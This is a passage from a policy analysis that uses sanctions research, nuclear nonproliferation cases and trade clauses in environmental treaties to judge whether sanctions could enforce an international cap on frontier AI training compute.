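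Targets that depended more on trade with the sender were more likely to give way once sanctions began, but not when sanctions were only threatened. Inducements were linked to the success of threats but not of sanctions themselves, perhaps because the targets they could persuade had already agreed. This finding favours the proposals that offer technical help and access to computing clusters before any embargo begins.

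### Whether more senders help

In TIES, sanctions by several senders succeeded in 170 of 335 cases (51%), and sanctions by one sender in 214 of 689 (31%). Morgan and colleagues report these rates without adjusting for the issue or the cost to the target.

HSE shows no such gap on average. The team scores the help the main sender received from other countries from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and the average is 2.1 for both successes and failures. The results differ by goal, though.

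| Sender's goal | Cooperation score in successes | Cooperation score in failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other major policy change | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 |
| Military impairment | 2.9 | 2.4 | +0.5 |
| Disrupting military adventures | 2.5 | 2.2 | +0.3 |
| Regime change | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Modest policy change | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

Hufbauer and colleagues take this as a sign that a great power can win small concessions alone but needs partners for ambitious goals. They do not think partners guarantee success, since the Arab League's boycott of Israel and the UN sanctions on Haiti both failed despite wide support. Cooperation had no significant effect in their regressions.

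In the sensitivity analysis, the involvement of an institution had a consistent effect once other factors were included, but the number of senders did not. Much of the gap between 51% and 31% may therefore come from the institutions through which many coalitions act, or from the higher costs that several senders can impose.

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used TIES to test several explanations for why earlier researchers had found no benefit from cooperation. They found that coalitions succeeded more often than single senders, and that the advantage depended on how many issues were at stake and whether an institution was involved. In theory, any concession on a single demand moves the target closer to what every member wants. When there are several demands, the target can offer a package that satisfies only some members, which may split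 the coalition. An institution can prevent this by settling a common position and binding its members to it.

The draft treaties bundle a compute limit with inspections, chip registration and export controls. A holdout could therefore offer inspectors access to its data centres but refuse the cap. Members worried mainly about secret military projects might accept this offer, while members who feared any large training run would not. On this theory, a coalition would do best to agree beforehand which demands it would give up.

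These studies mostly predate the financial sanctions of the past two decades. The Global Sanctions Data Base has separated unilateral from multilateral cases since its third release, which Yalcin and colleagues published in 2022, so researchers can now repeat the comparison on more recent cases.

### Coalitions that fall apart

The idea that partners could make sanctions less effective comes from *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000). Drezner used the 1990 edition of the HSE data and excluded cases that regular military force had settled, which left 110 cases. The main sender had no help in 61 of them and significant help in only ten. An international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions in 24.

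Drezner considered three explanations for why cooperation had not seemed to help:

- Senders might look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, so that cooperation would go with failure without causing it.
- Partners might have to agree on a rigid principle that leaves no room to compromise with the target.
- The coalition might hold together at first and then fall apart.

He found little support for the first two. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or against hostile targets, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer.

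The evidence fitted the third explanation. More cooperation went with significantly smaller concessions, but only when no international organisation backed the sanctions. In the regression, each point of GNP that the target lost added 0.19 to the success score. Moving from no help to significant help in an informal coalition lowered the score by 1.67, roughly cancelling the benefit of nine points of lost GNP. Significant help through an organisation scored 0.17 higher than acting alone. Organisations seem to have kept cooperation from reducing concessions, but they did not make it much more effective than acting alone.

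The 1980 grain embargo shows how a coalition can unravel. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales to it, and eight days later the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of the restrictions. Within days Moscow offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina broke its promise. Australia and Canada then did the same. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office. HSE still rates cooperation as fairly high because its score is based on what the partners first promised.

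Drezner concluded that a coalition is in more danger from governments changing their minds, and from targets knowing that they might, than from smuggling by private firms. He reasoned that if smuggling were the main problem, informal cooperation would not raise the cost to the target. But the cost rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved.

The political scientist Lisa Martin had already studied how such coalitions form, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). Drezner takes from her work that the leading sender must put a good deal of money and diplomatic effort into getting other states to join, and that each state gains more from taking part when more of the others do. A coalition can therefore grow quickly out of weak commitments and shrink just as quickly. In this account, institutions help by letting members see that the others are keeping their promises. They can also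 compensate members who lose trade, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq, and give a government cover against its own exporters. In 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without United Nations approval, partly because of embarrassing financial links between Japanese parties and a Korean residents' group.

Drezner's result has not held up well in the later HSE data. A similar test in the 2007 regressions, which combines the level of cooperation with the support of an organisation, found no significant effect. But Drezner counted any organisation that backed the sanctions, while Hufbauer and colleagues counted only those to which the target also belonged. Hufbauer and colleagues also kept the wars that Drezner had removed. Drezner's sample has only ten cases of significant cooperation, so a few different codings could change the result.

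The difference in definitions matters for a compute treaty because a member accused of cheating would belong to the organisation punishing it, while a state that had never signed would not. The 2007 team expected an organisation to carry more weight with its own members, but its regressions did not support this. The more consistent finding, from TIES, is that an institution's involvement helps. This may be partly because institutions agree to act mainly when the case against the target is strong.

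The grain embargo suggests that suppliers could also undermine an AI coalition's embargo. A holdout that could not buy advanced chips would pay far more than 25% above the market price, and each supplier would know that the others were getting the same offers. Having few suppliers makes the coalition easier to monitor, but it also means that one defection could undo most of the embargo. Drezner's evidence suggests that an informal promise among chip-producing governments would be a weak basis for a threat.

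### Black knights

Researchers call a state that helps a target withstand sanctions a "black knight". The Soviet Union was one for Cuba, and the United States was one for Yugoslavia when Moscow put pressure on it. A black knight can offset the economic damage and strengthen the target government's standing at home.

In the HSE dataset, targets received outside help in 11% of successes and 23% of failures. Senders succeeded in 8 of 39 cases (21%) when the target had a black knight (an outside supporter) and in 62 of 165 (38%) when it did not. When senders sought military impairment or a major policy change, they succeeded in 2 of 15 cases where the target had outside help and 17 of 47 where it did not.

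The gap matters less on closer study. In the 2007 regressions, outside help cut the odds of success by more than half, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Drezner's estimate was also negative and not statistically significant. Cause and effect can also run both ways. Sanctions with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the others, and a long dispute gives more states the time and motive to step in.

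Bryan Early's *Unmasking the Black Knights* (2011) examined whether outside help for a target weakens sanctions. According to Demena and van Bergeijk, Early noted that most theories expect it to, but that researchers had found surprisingly little evidence that it does. Early also found that American sanctions were less likely to work against allies and democracies, the opposite of what the HSE figures suggest.

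Demena and van Bergeijk suggest that aid might even help the sender, because a lender may make its support conditional on the target giving way, and a target that relies on aid may not develop other trading partners. They also say that their results link aid to greater success. But the results show that studies that take aid into account report different effects for relations and duration than studies that don't. They do not show whether aid itself makes a target more or less likely to concede.

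Senders have often tried to stop black knights by penalising foreign companies that trade with the target. Hufbauer and colleagues say that American attempts to force allies into line this way have been costly and have never worked. Drezner is less dismissive of the 1996 law aimed at foreign companies investing in Iran and Libya. He says it helped keep foreign capital out of Iran, though Iran's policies did not change, so both views can be right.

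A black knight can help the target of a general sanction with loans, cheap oil or a market for exports, but none of these would replace the processors lost to an embargo on AI chips. The helper would have to supply chips or rent out computing time in its own data centres, and only a few states have enough of either for a frontier training run. China is the obvious candidate if it stays outside the coalition. If the United States and China led the coalition together, a holdout would have almost nobody to turn to, although a wealthy member could still quietly let the holdout's developers use its data centres.

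## Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes

A compute limit would require some governments to give up a technology that they expect to bring lasting military advantage. Few cases in the general datasets involve such a demand, and most of those concern nuclear weapons. As with AI compute, a few suppliers controlled the key inputs. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state extracts from used reactor fuel by reprocessing, and for decades only a handful of industrial countries could export enrichment or reprocessing plants. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, already recommended punishing violators, as Paul recalls in *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*.

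### Preventing a start and stopping a programme

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, makes the main case that American sanctions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that the successes are hard to see because the sanctions kept governments from starting weapons programmes in the first place.

In Miller's account, a threat of sanctions deters a state only if it is credible and the state has a lot to lose. Until the mid-1970s the United States had no settled policy of punishing states that sought nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed laws that penalised countries for taking certain steps towards a weapon, and Miller treats the threat as credible from 1976. Miller measures a state's dependence on the United States by its trade with the country, the American economic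 and military aid it receives, and the American troops stationed on its territory.

The statistical test uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. If the laws deterred anyone, dependence should make a state less likely to start a programme after 1976 and should matter less before then. The results fit that pattern, and dependence significantly reduced the odds that a state would pursue nuclear weapons after 1976, even when Miller controlled for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a doctoral dissertation on the same question, Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions.

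According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards. If the first number is eleven, and the 13 starts were scattered at random over the forty years to 2000, two or fewer would fall in the second half only about 1% of the time. Researchers date secret programmes differently, so another count might add a case or two. The decline is still probably not due to chance, although this calculation cannot show what caused it.

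Sanctions did much worse against programmes already under way. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, takes from the book that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 such cases, or 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%, so the result doesn't establish that nuclear demands fail more often than other demands. It does fit the selection effect that the bargaining models predict.

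Imposed sanctions can still work if the target misjudged them. The target may have started its programme before the threat of sanctions was credible, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or it may have expected only American sanctions and then faced a much broader coalition. Miller uses the second explanation for why Iraq backed down and why Iran did so for a time.

### Two allies that stopped

South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. American officials warned that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with Washington, and in early 1976 Seoul cancelled the purchase. South Korea relied on the United States for its defence and much of its trade, so Washington could threaten it with losses far greater than the programme's benefits.

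The United States also offered South Korea protection. Alexander Lanoszka opens *Atomic Assurance* (2018) with a meeting in Seoul in mid-1977, at which a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend to South Korea the "nuclear umbrella" it had given Japan. The suggestion made no sense to the American ambassador, because South Korea was already covered. Governments evidently need such promises repeated. In April 2023 Washington agreed to closer consultation on nuclear issues and more visible deployments around Korea, and Seoul reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, interpret this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint. A coalition that asked an ally to stop training frontier models would have no similar protection ready to offer, unless its members promised to protect the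 ally against a state that cheated.

Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing, but the work continued in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor the programme depended on. Miller uses the case to show that sanctions can halt a programme if the state depends on the country threatening them and underestimated the threat. That is a fair conclusion, but the shutdown came twelve years after the promise, and the Americans needed an informant to bring it about. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, adds that Taiwan may have believed the early threats and carried on anyway, either because it expected the Americans to abandon it whatever it did or because it thought it could hide the work. A government that signed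 a compute limit under pressure and kept undeclared chips might reason the same way.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States cut off aid in the late 1970s and persuaded France to back out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. By then Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, so it still had a route to the bomb.

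After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. It waived the sanctions and in 1981 agreed to $3.2 billion in aid over six years. It cut most aid again in 1990, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Andrew Coe, who also reviewed Miller's book, thinks the aid failed as an inducement because Pakistan expected to receive it whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme. Miller suggests that a bigger offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. The case is a warning for any coalition whose members may need a holdout's help on other matters.

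North Korea traded little with the United States, so Miller's theory predicts that American sanctions would have little effect. The Agreed Framework of 1994 worked better for a while. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for energy supplies and an easing of sanctions. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits, North Korea started a secret enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and tested its first bomb in 2006. It now has high-yield weapons and missiles that can reach the United States. Sanctions have made the country poorer and may have slowed its weapons programme, but MIRI's description of North Korea as a good example of how to handle defiant states is hard to defend.

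### Libya's bargain

Libya started seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s. It depended so little on the United States that American sanctions alone achieved nothing on the nuclear issue. It gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances.

No one can say how much sanctions contributed to Libya's decision in 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme, because too much else happened that year. Muammar Qaddafi's government had spent more than a decade under UN or American restrictions and wanted foreign investment in its oil industry. It approached Britain and the United States in March, as they were about to invade Iraq. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so the programme was no longer secret. Libya was also far from having a weapon, so it gave up less than Pakistan would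 have. Jacob (2023), who compares Libya with Iraq, Taiwan and Iran, finds that sanctions have at times been a significant intermediate cause of restraint, either by limiting a programme's resources or by changing the government's motives. These two effects roughly correspond to denial and coercion.

### Iran

American sanctions on Iran had little effect on its nuclear work while it could sell oil to other countries. The UN Security Council added its own sanctions from 2006, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran kept installing centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2013. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate. The National Interest's *Iran and the Nuclear Sanctions Debate* attributed Rouhani's victory to sanctions, although it also blamed mismanagement for some of the economic damage.

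The pressure did not produce the complete capitulation that some people had expected. The Center for Global Development's *Squeezing Iran into Submission* (2013), written by a researcher who had studied more than 200 episodes, had warned that sanctions had never achieved an unconditional surrender in a comparable case. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran kept enriching uranium, but only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. It limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and admitted more inspectors. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions. Miller accepts that these inducements mattered as well as the pressure. A compute treaty would similarly require inspections and a numerical cap on a technology with civilian uses.

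In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. China kept buying Iranian oil, and according to Anderson and colleagues, those sales were higher by 2022 than in 2017, when American sanctions did not apply to them. Colin Kahl, who worked on the 2015 negotiations, had pointed out in 2018 that Washington could hardly get a better deal with less leverage than it had in 2015.

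Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors estimated that Iran had by then accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In August, Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the UN resolution that had endorsed the 2015 deal. The clause would restore the old sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote any permanent member could veto. The sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. By September 2026 there was a US-Iran war, and diplomacy over it was moving oil prices, according to a commentary that month from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

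Sanctions deserve a good part of the credit for the 2015 limits, which Iran observed for more than three years after they took effect. The American sanctions after 2018 did not produce similar limits. Changes to the programme since June 2025 are mainly the result of bombing, and under Pape's rule any concession Iran makes after a war would count as a success for military force.

The UN clause is still worth copying because it reverses the rule in MIRI's draft treaty, under which a founder accused of cheating could apparently block sanctions against itself. But the clause restores only the legal obligation, and a great power that rejects the sanctions can go on trading.

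### Other causes of the decline

Miller's finding about deterrence depends on events that did not happen, so rival explanations matter more than they would in a count of concessions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, six years before the 1976 cutoff in Miller's test. Fuhrmann points out that the variable for the years after 1976 may capture some effect of the treaty, which could have changed expectations even among states that had not joined. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself. This is a good answer for those six years, but it doesn't settle whether the treaty grew stronger as more states joined. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with a large share of the success in limiting proliferation. The treaty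 explanation and Miller's partly overlap, because the United States built the treaty and pressed other states to ratify it. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose book was reviewed by Amadae, Miller and colleagues, gives the regime most of the credit and argues that it worked mainly because American power backed it.

Suppliers also tightened their rules in the 1970s through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Macdonald thinks the group's effects are hard to separate from those of the sanctions laws. Miller doubts that export controls do much without penalties to enforce them. Several states have begun programmes since the late 1970s, but none of them was firmly aligned with the United States, and Miller asks why export controls would have stopped only America's friends. But Miller also reports that European governments exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including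 Israel, Pakistan and Iraq, and that there are no clear cases after that. This looks like a successful denial policy, though American pressure on the suppliers may have helped it work. The evidence therefore supports using sanctions and supply controls together, but it is weak evidence for the effect of either alone.

Jayita Sarkar, a historian on the same panel, objects that Washington applied its policy selectively. The Carter administration kept sending reactor fuel to India after the 1978 law, and the United States ignored Pakistan's programme when that suited it. Sarkar also thinks that relative economic decline in the 1970s had already weakened US influence over Europe and Japan. Miller accepts the exceptions but answers that the change was still large, because Washington had rarely threatened anyone before 1964 and had even considered helping France with its bomb. The exceptions may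 matter less for deterrence than Sarkar suggests, because a government deciding whether to start a programme could not know that it would be as useful to Washington as Pakistan turned out to be.

Coe thinks Miller's book neglects the Soviet Union. On Coe's account, if the United States had let its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviets would have let theirs do the same, and both superpowers would have lost influence over their allies, so they shared an interest in stopping any other country from getting the weapons. If Coe is right, part of the effect Miller finds came from cooperation between two rivals that each had leverage over their own allies. That would be encouraging for a compute limit led by the United States and China, but discouraging if either of them opposed the limit.

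The evidence is weakest on what the deterred governments were thinking. Macdonald notes that Miller mostly infers their reasoning from what they did, and that a state may abstain for reasons of its own. Miller agrees, and blames a shortage of declassified records and the languages involved. Sweden or Japan might not have built a bomb whatever American policy was. The regression removes some of these doubts by comparing dependent with independent states before and after 1976, but it has fewer than 18 programme starts to explain.

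### Whether relief follows compliance

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for CNAS, Miller worries less about making threats credible than about making promises credible. A government has no reason to comply if it expects the sanctions to stay whatever it does. The concession inequality shows how much this matters. If a target thinks that relief will follow compliance with probability p, then complying saves it only p × C_T, and it gives way when

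p × C_T > V + R

A government facing sanctions worth $500 billion, which gives the promise of relief even odds, weighs them as if they were worth $250 billion.

The American record gives targets reason to set p low. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, yet the embargo stayed, and in 2003 the United States invaded on the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. In 2011, eight years after Libya's deal, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow Qaddafi. Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was complying with its deal. Miller (2024) adds Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, to the cases that make the United States look untrustworthy.

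Broken promises of sanctions relief should do more to weaken efforts to make states give up nuclear programmes than efforts to deter them from starting. A state that never starts a programme doesn't need relief, only confidence that it will be left alone if it abstains, although a government that Washington dislikes for other reasons may doubt even that. So far the damage is easier to see in the talks with Iran and North Korea than among American allies, none of which has restarted a weapons programme, despite a lively debate in South Korea.

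Miller proposes that presidents consult Congress on such deals, so that a successor is less likely to abandon them, and that relief arrive quickly, with export credits if banks and companies hesitate. Miller would also lift some sanctions imposed over other disputes when the nuclear issue is the priority. Anderson and colleagues doubt that American politics will allow this kind of consistency, since the two parties no longer agree on foreign policy. A compute treaty could avoid part of the problem by specifying the acts that end each penalty and by sharing the decision among several governments. The promise of relief would still depend on the states that control the chips, which would have to resume sales.

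### Where the parallel fails

Miller's encouraging result concerns states that have not started a nuclear weapons programme. Frontier AI programmes already exist in the strongest states, so the relevant figure for them is three in 22, and probably lower. Most targets in those 22 cases were middling or poor countries. No coalition has used sanctions to make a great power give up nuclear weapons, and none has tried very hard. South Africa is the only state that built its own bombs and then dismantled them, and it did so around 1990, as the Cold War threat receded and white rule was ending.

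Companies began training frontier models before any coalition had threatened to punish them, much as South Korea and Taiwan, the successful cases, began their nuclear programmes before the American laws. The companies' governments have therefore not already weighed the penalty and accepted it. This could make sanctions more effective against an ally with large data centres, which depends on the sender as South Korea did. It would help much less against China or the United States, which depend far less on any single sender.

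The other large difference is that nuclear weapons earn no money, and a government can give them up and keep its power stations. Civilian nuclear power can even help the countries that impose sanctions. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that states with nuclear power are not especially likely to acquire the bomb, partly because sanctions would cost them more. A summary from the Belfer Center at Harvard adds that American intelligence detected weapons programmes sooner in these states, which were also more likely to face sanctions.

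A profitable AI model may also be a dangerous one. A compute cap would let developers sell any model trained below it, as the 2015 deal let Iran keep some enrichment, but customers pay most for the strongest systems. Companies would therefore lose income on every model the cap ruled out and would lobby against signing. Bomb designers could not lobby in this way because they had no customers. The holdout's dependence on foreign chips gives the coalition some of the leverage that reactor sales once gave Washington.

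That leverage lasted only as long as the suppliers were few and agreed on the conditions. Anderson and colleagues cite a count in which the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, and China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to renounce enrichment in a binding agreement. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, and the United States settled for a statement of intent.

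## Treaties and rules that penalise outsiders

The United States could not hold Vietnam to strict nuclear terms because nothing obliged Japan and Russia to insist on the same ones. Some treaties avoid this problem by requiring every member to restrict trade with non-members, which is known as a non-party trade measure. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, gives two purposes for such clauses. They give outsiders a reason to join, and they stop outsiders from benefiting from members' efforts without making similar ones. Governments have also penalised other states over illegal fishing, terrorist financing and carbon emissions, often under rules the targets did not help write.

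### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and cleaning circuit boards. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, but later meetings changed this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used only small amounts of CFCs got ten extra years.

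Under Article 4, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (used in many fire extinguishers) from outsiders in January 1990, and stop exporting them to outsiders in January 1993. By May 1993 they also had to ban imports from outsiders of six kinds of product containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. The drafters had also planned to ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members dropped that plan in 1993, after experts advised that tracing the chemicals would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified.

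An outsider could avoid the trade restrictions without signing the Montreal Protocol. Paragraph 8 of *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) lets members trade with an outsider if they find that it fully obeys the Protocol's controls and has submitted the data to show it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a committee of ten members checked the data from outsiders that applied. The restrictions therefore penalised using the chemicals without limits rather than refusing to sign.

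Exporting members also had a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, so every tonne it sold them counted against its limit.

By September 1997, 163 states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The 24 states outside it had about 120 million people in total. Most were new states or states at war, and none made or used much of the chemicals it controls. Membership has since become universal. No other penalty on outsiders has a comparable record, and advocates of trade measures cite this case more than any other.

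### Why the threat may have been enough

The economist Scott Barrett makes the best-known argument that the trade clause was responsible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) points out that without the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders, CFC production would have moved to countries with no limits, and members would have lost both the business and the environmental benefit. Because members were better off imposing the ban, outsiders believed they would impose it.

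Members legally imposed the restrictions on the dates above, although Barrett writes that they never did. Barrett's claim best fits the ban on goods made with CFCs, which members threatened but never adopted.

The pressure also grew as more countries joined. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country A, that it would get F in aid if it joined, and that losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it L. If members account for a share s of that trade, joining pays when

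s × L + F > A

Without aid, a hypothetical country with A at 4 and L at 10 joins once members account for more than 40% of its trade. Aid worth 3 lowers that threshold to 10%. Each new member raises s for all the states still outside, so a few early members can lead many more to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* calls this a tipping point that all but forced countries to sign.

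South Korea is the strongest single case for the view that trade penalties led countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost much more than any aid would cover. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the planned ban on goods made with CFCs threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992, at least partly because of this threat. A year later, members concluded that the ban was impractical, and nobody could have enforced it at a reasonable cost.

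### Other reasons to join

The timing of accessions suggests that the threat of trade restrictions was not enough by itself. The import ban began in January 1990, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries had joined when members met in London later that year. India and China said openly that they would not join without money. Members agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of poorer members, with $160 million for the first three years plus $80 million for when India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly, but the deadlines for the export and product bans were also approaching, so the dates do not show how much of the rise was due to the money. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the causes, but thinks that the Fund brought in India and China and that the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else.

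Joining also required little of developing countries at first. The rules allowed India's use of CFCs and halons to almost triple between 1986 and 1994, and China's to nearly double. A government that signed kept its supply of the chemicals and could delay cutting its use for years.

Cheap substitutes reduced that sacrifice further. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. American companies still argued in 1987 that no economically viable alternatives existed. Equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on CFCs, but many users found that replacing them saved money. Barrett gives the trade clause much of the credit but also calls the conditions unusually favourable. Every country stood to lose from ozone depletion, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make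 the substitutes.

A statistical test counts against the idea of a tipping point. If trade pressure drove accessions, a country should have ratified sooner when its main trading partners had already done so. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence of this and concluded that most states had acted without regard to what others did. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States and Europe, the largest markets, were in the Protocol from early on, so most exporters faced much the same threat whatever their other partners did. Still, nobody has shown statistically that the trade ban caused the accessions.

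The Kigali Amendment of 2016 comes closer to testing the threat alone, because its ban on trade with outsiders does not start until 2033. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes the ban as designed to create growing pressure to join once enough countries have done so. UNEP's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists 169 ratifications by the end of October 2025, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Haiti joins global effort against climate change* (2026) reports that Haiti became the 173rd party to ratify in April 2026. That is 87% of the Protocol's 198 parties, almost seven years before any penalty applies. But the Fund pays for this phase-down as well, and developing countries again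 have later deadlines, so the threat is not the only incentive to join.

### Harsh on outsiders, gentle with members

Members that broke the rules were treated much more mildly than outsiders. In the mid-1990s Russia and several other former communist states could not meet their deadlines. They reported themselves to the committee, which helped them get international funding on condition that it approved their plans. Victor explains that some governments doubted they could comply themselves, so they did not want a procedure that could cut off a member's trade. The committee did have some influence through funding. Mauritania had failed to report data, and it responded almost at once when the committee threatened to remove its funding. In a later article, Victor judged that the Protocol's own enforcement could deal only with fairly minor violations, and that the stronger sanctions came from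 outside it.

This leniency made violations easier. By the late 1990s smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled. More recently, atmospheric measurements have pointed to new Chinese production of a banned CFC. Barrett argues that penalties must apply equally to states that refuse to join and states that join and disobey, because otherwise signing becomes a way to avoid the obligation. A compute limit would need equal penalties more than the ozone treaty did, because a few months of illegal training could produce the system the limit was meant to prevent, while a few years of illegal CFC production slightly delays the recovery of the ozone layer.

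Members have since linked the Protocol to trade agreements, whose benefits they can also withhold. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, identify 44 regional trade agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries in more of these agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster, and trade agreements without an ozone clause had some effect on ratification too. The clauses also limited use of the chemicals, even where the trade agreement did not make the clauses enforceable. Lundberg and colleagues infer that a trade agreement may only need to refer to a binding treaty to have this effect. However, states that care more about the ozone layer may be more likely to sign ozone clauses, which could explain their faster ratification.

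### Do trade clauses attract members in general?

The Montreal Protocol is one treaty with unusual advantages, so a larger sample helps. The working paper *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts the trade clauses in 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 and compares how many states joined each treaty after it took effect. Each additional clause restricting trade is associated with about 15% more accessions, after adjusting for the treaty's length and age. Clauses that make trade easier have no clear effect.

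Controlling for the founding members' combined population or national income cuts the estimated effect of trade restrictions by a third to a half and leaves it statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. That makes sense if outsiders join mainly to keep their access to large markets, and it suggests that a trade clause among small founders would achieve less. Treaties with funding or technical assistance also attracted more members. The study shows only a correlation, and negotiators may have put trade clauses in the treaties that states were most likely to join anyway.

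### Wildlife and fish

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, or CITES, also penalises members. Its standing committee can recommend that all members suspend wildlife trade with a state that lacks proper laws or ignores the rules. Thailand faced a suspension in 1991, passed a new wildlife law and regained its trade in 1992. Italy's suspension began in 1992 and ended in 1993, after it tightened its controls. Both states had much larger export interests to protect, and a wildlife law was a small burden for them. Members cut off the United Arab Emirates' wildlife trade in 1985, and it left the convention in 1988 before rejoining in 1990. These three prominent cases are not a fair sample, but the Emirates' departure illustrates Barrett's point that a penalty on members invites them to leave unless leaving would hurt them just as much.

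Fishing states faced a similar choice from the 1990s. The members of ICCAT, a commission that manages Atlantic tuna, limited imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member states. Shipowners who had registered in those states because it was cheap and the rules were lax lost their best markets, and they pressed the governments to join. The working paper on environmental treaties lists Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone among the states that reformed their fisheries and joined.

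But the European Union later warned four of the five for failing to control illegal fishing. Since 2010 the EU has required a certificate from the flag state for most imported sea fish. If the European Commission thinks a government tolerates illegal fishing, it issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and starts talks on reform. If the talks fail, it issues a red card, and EU countries stop buying fish caught by that state's vessels. Belize, Panama, Saint Vincent and Sierra Leone all got yellow cards, and Belize and Saint Vincent later got red cards. Joining the tuna commission evidently had not been enough to make their governments police their ships.

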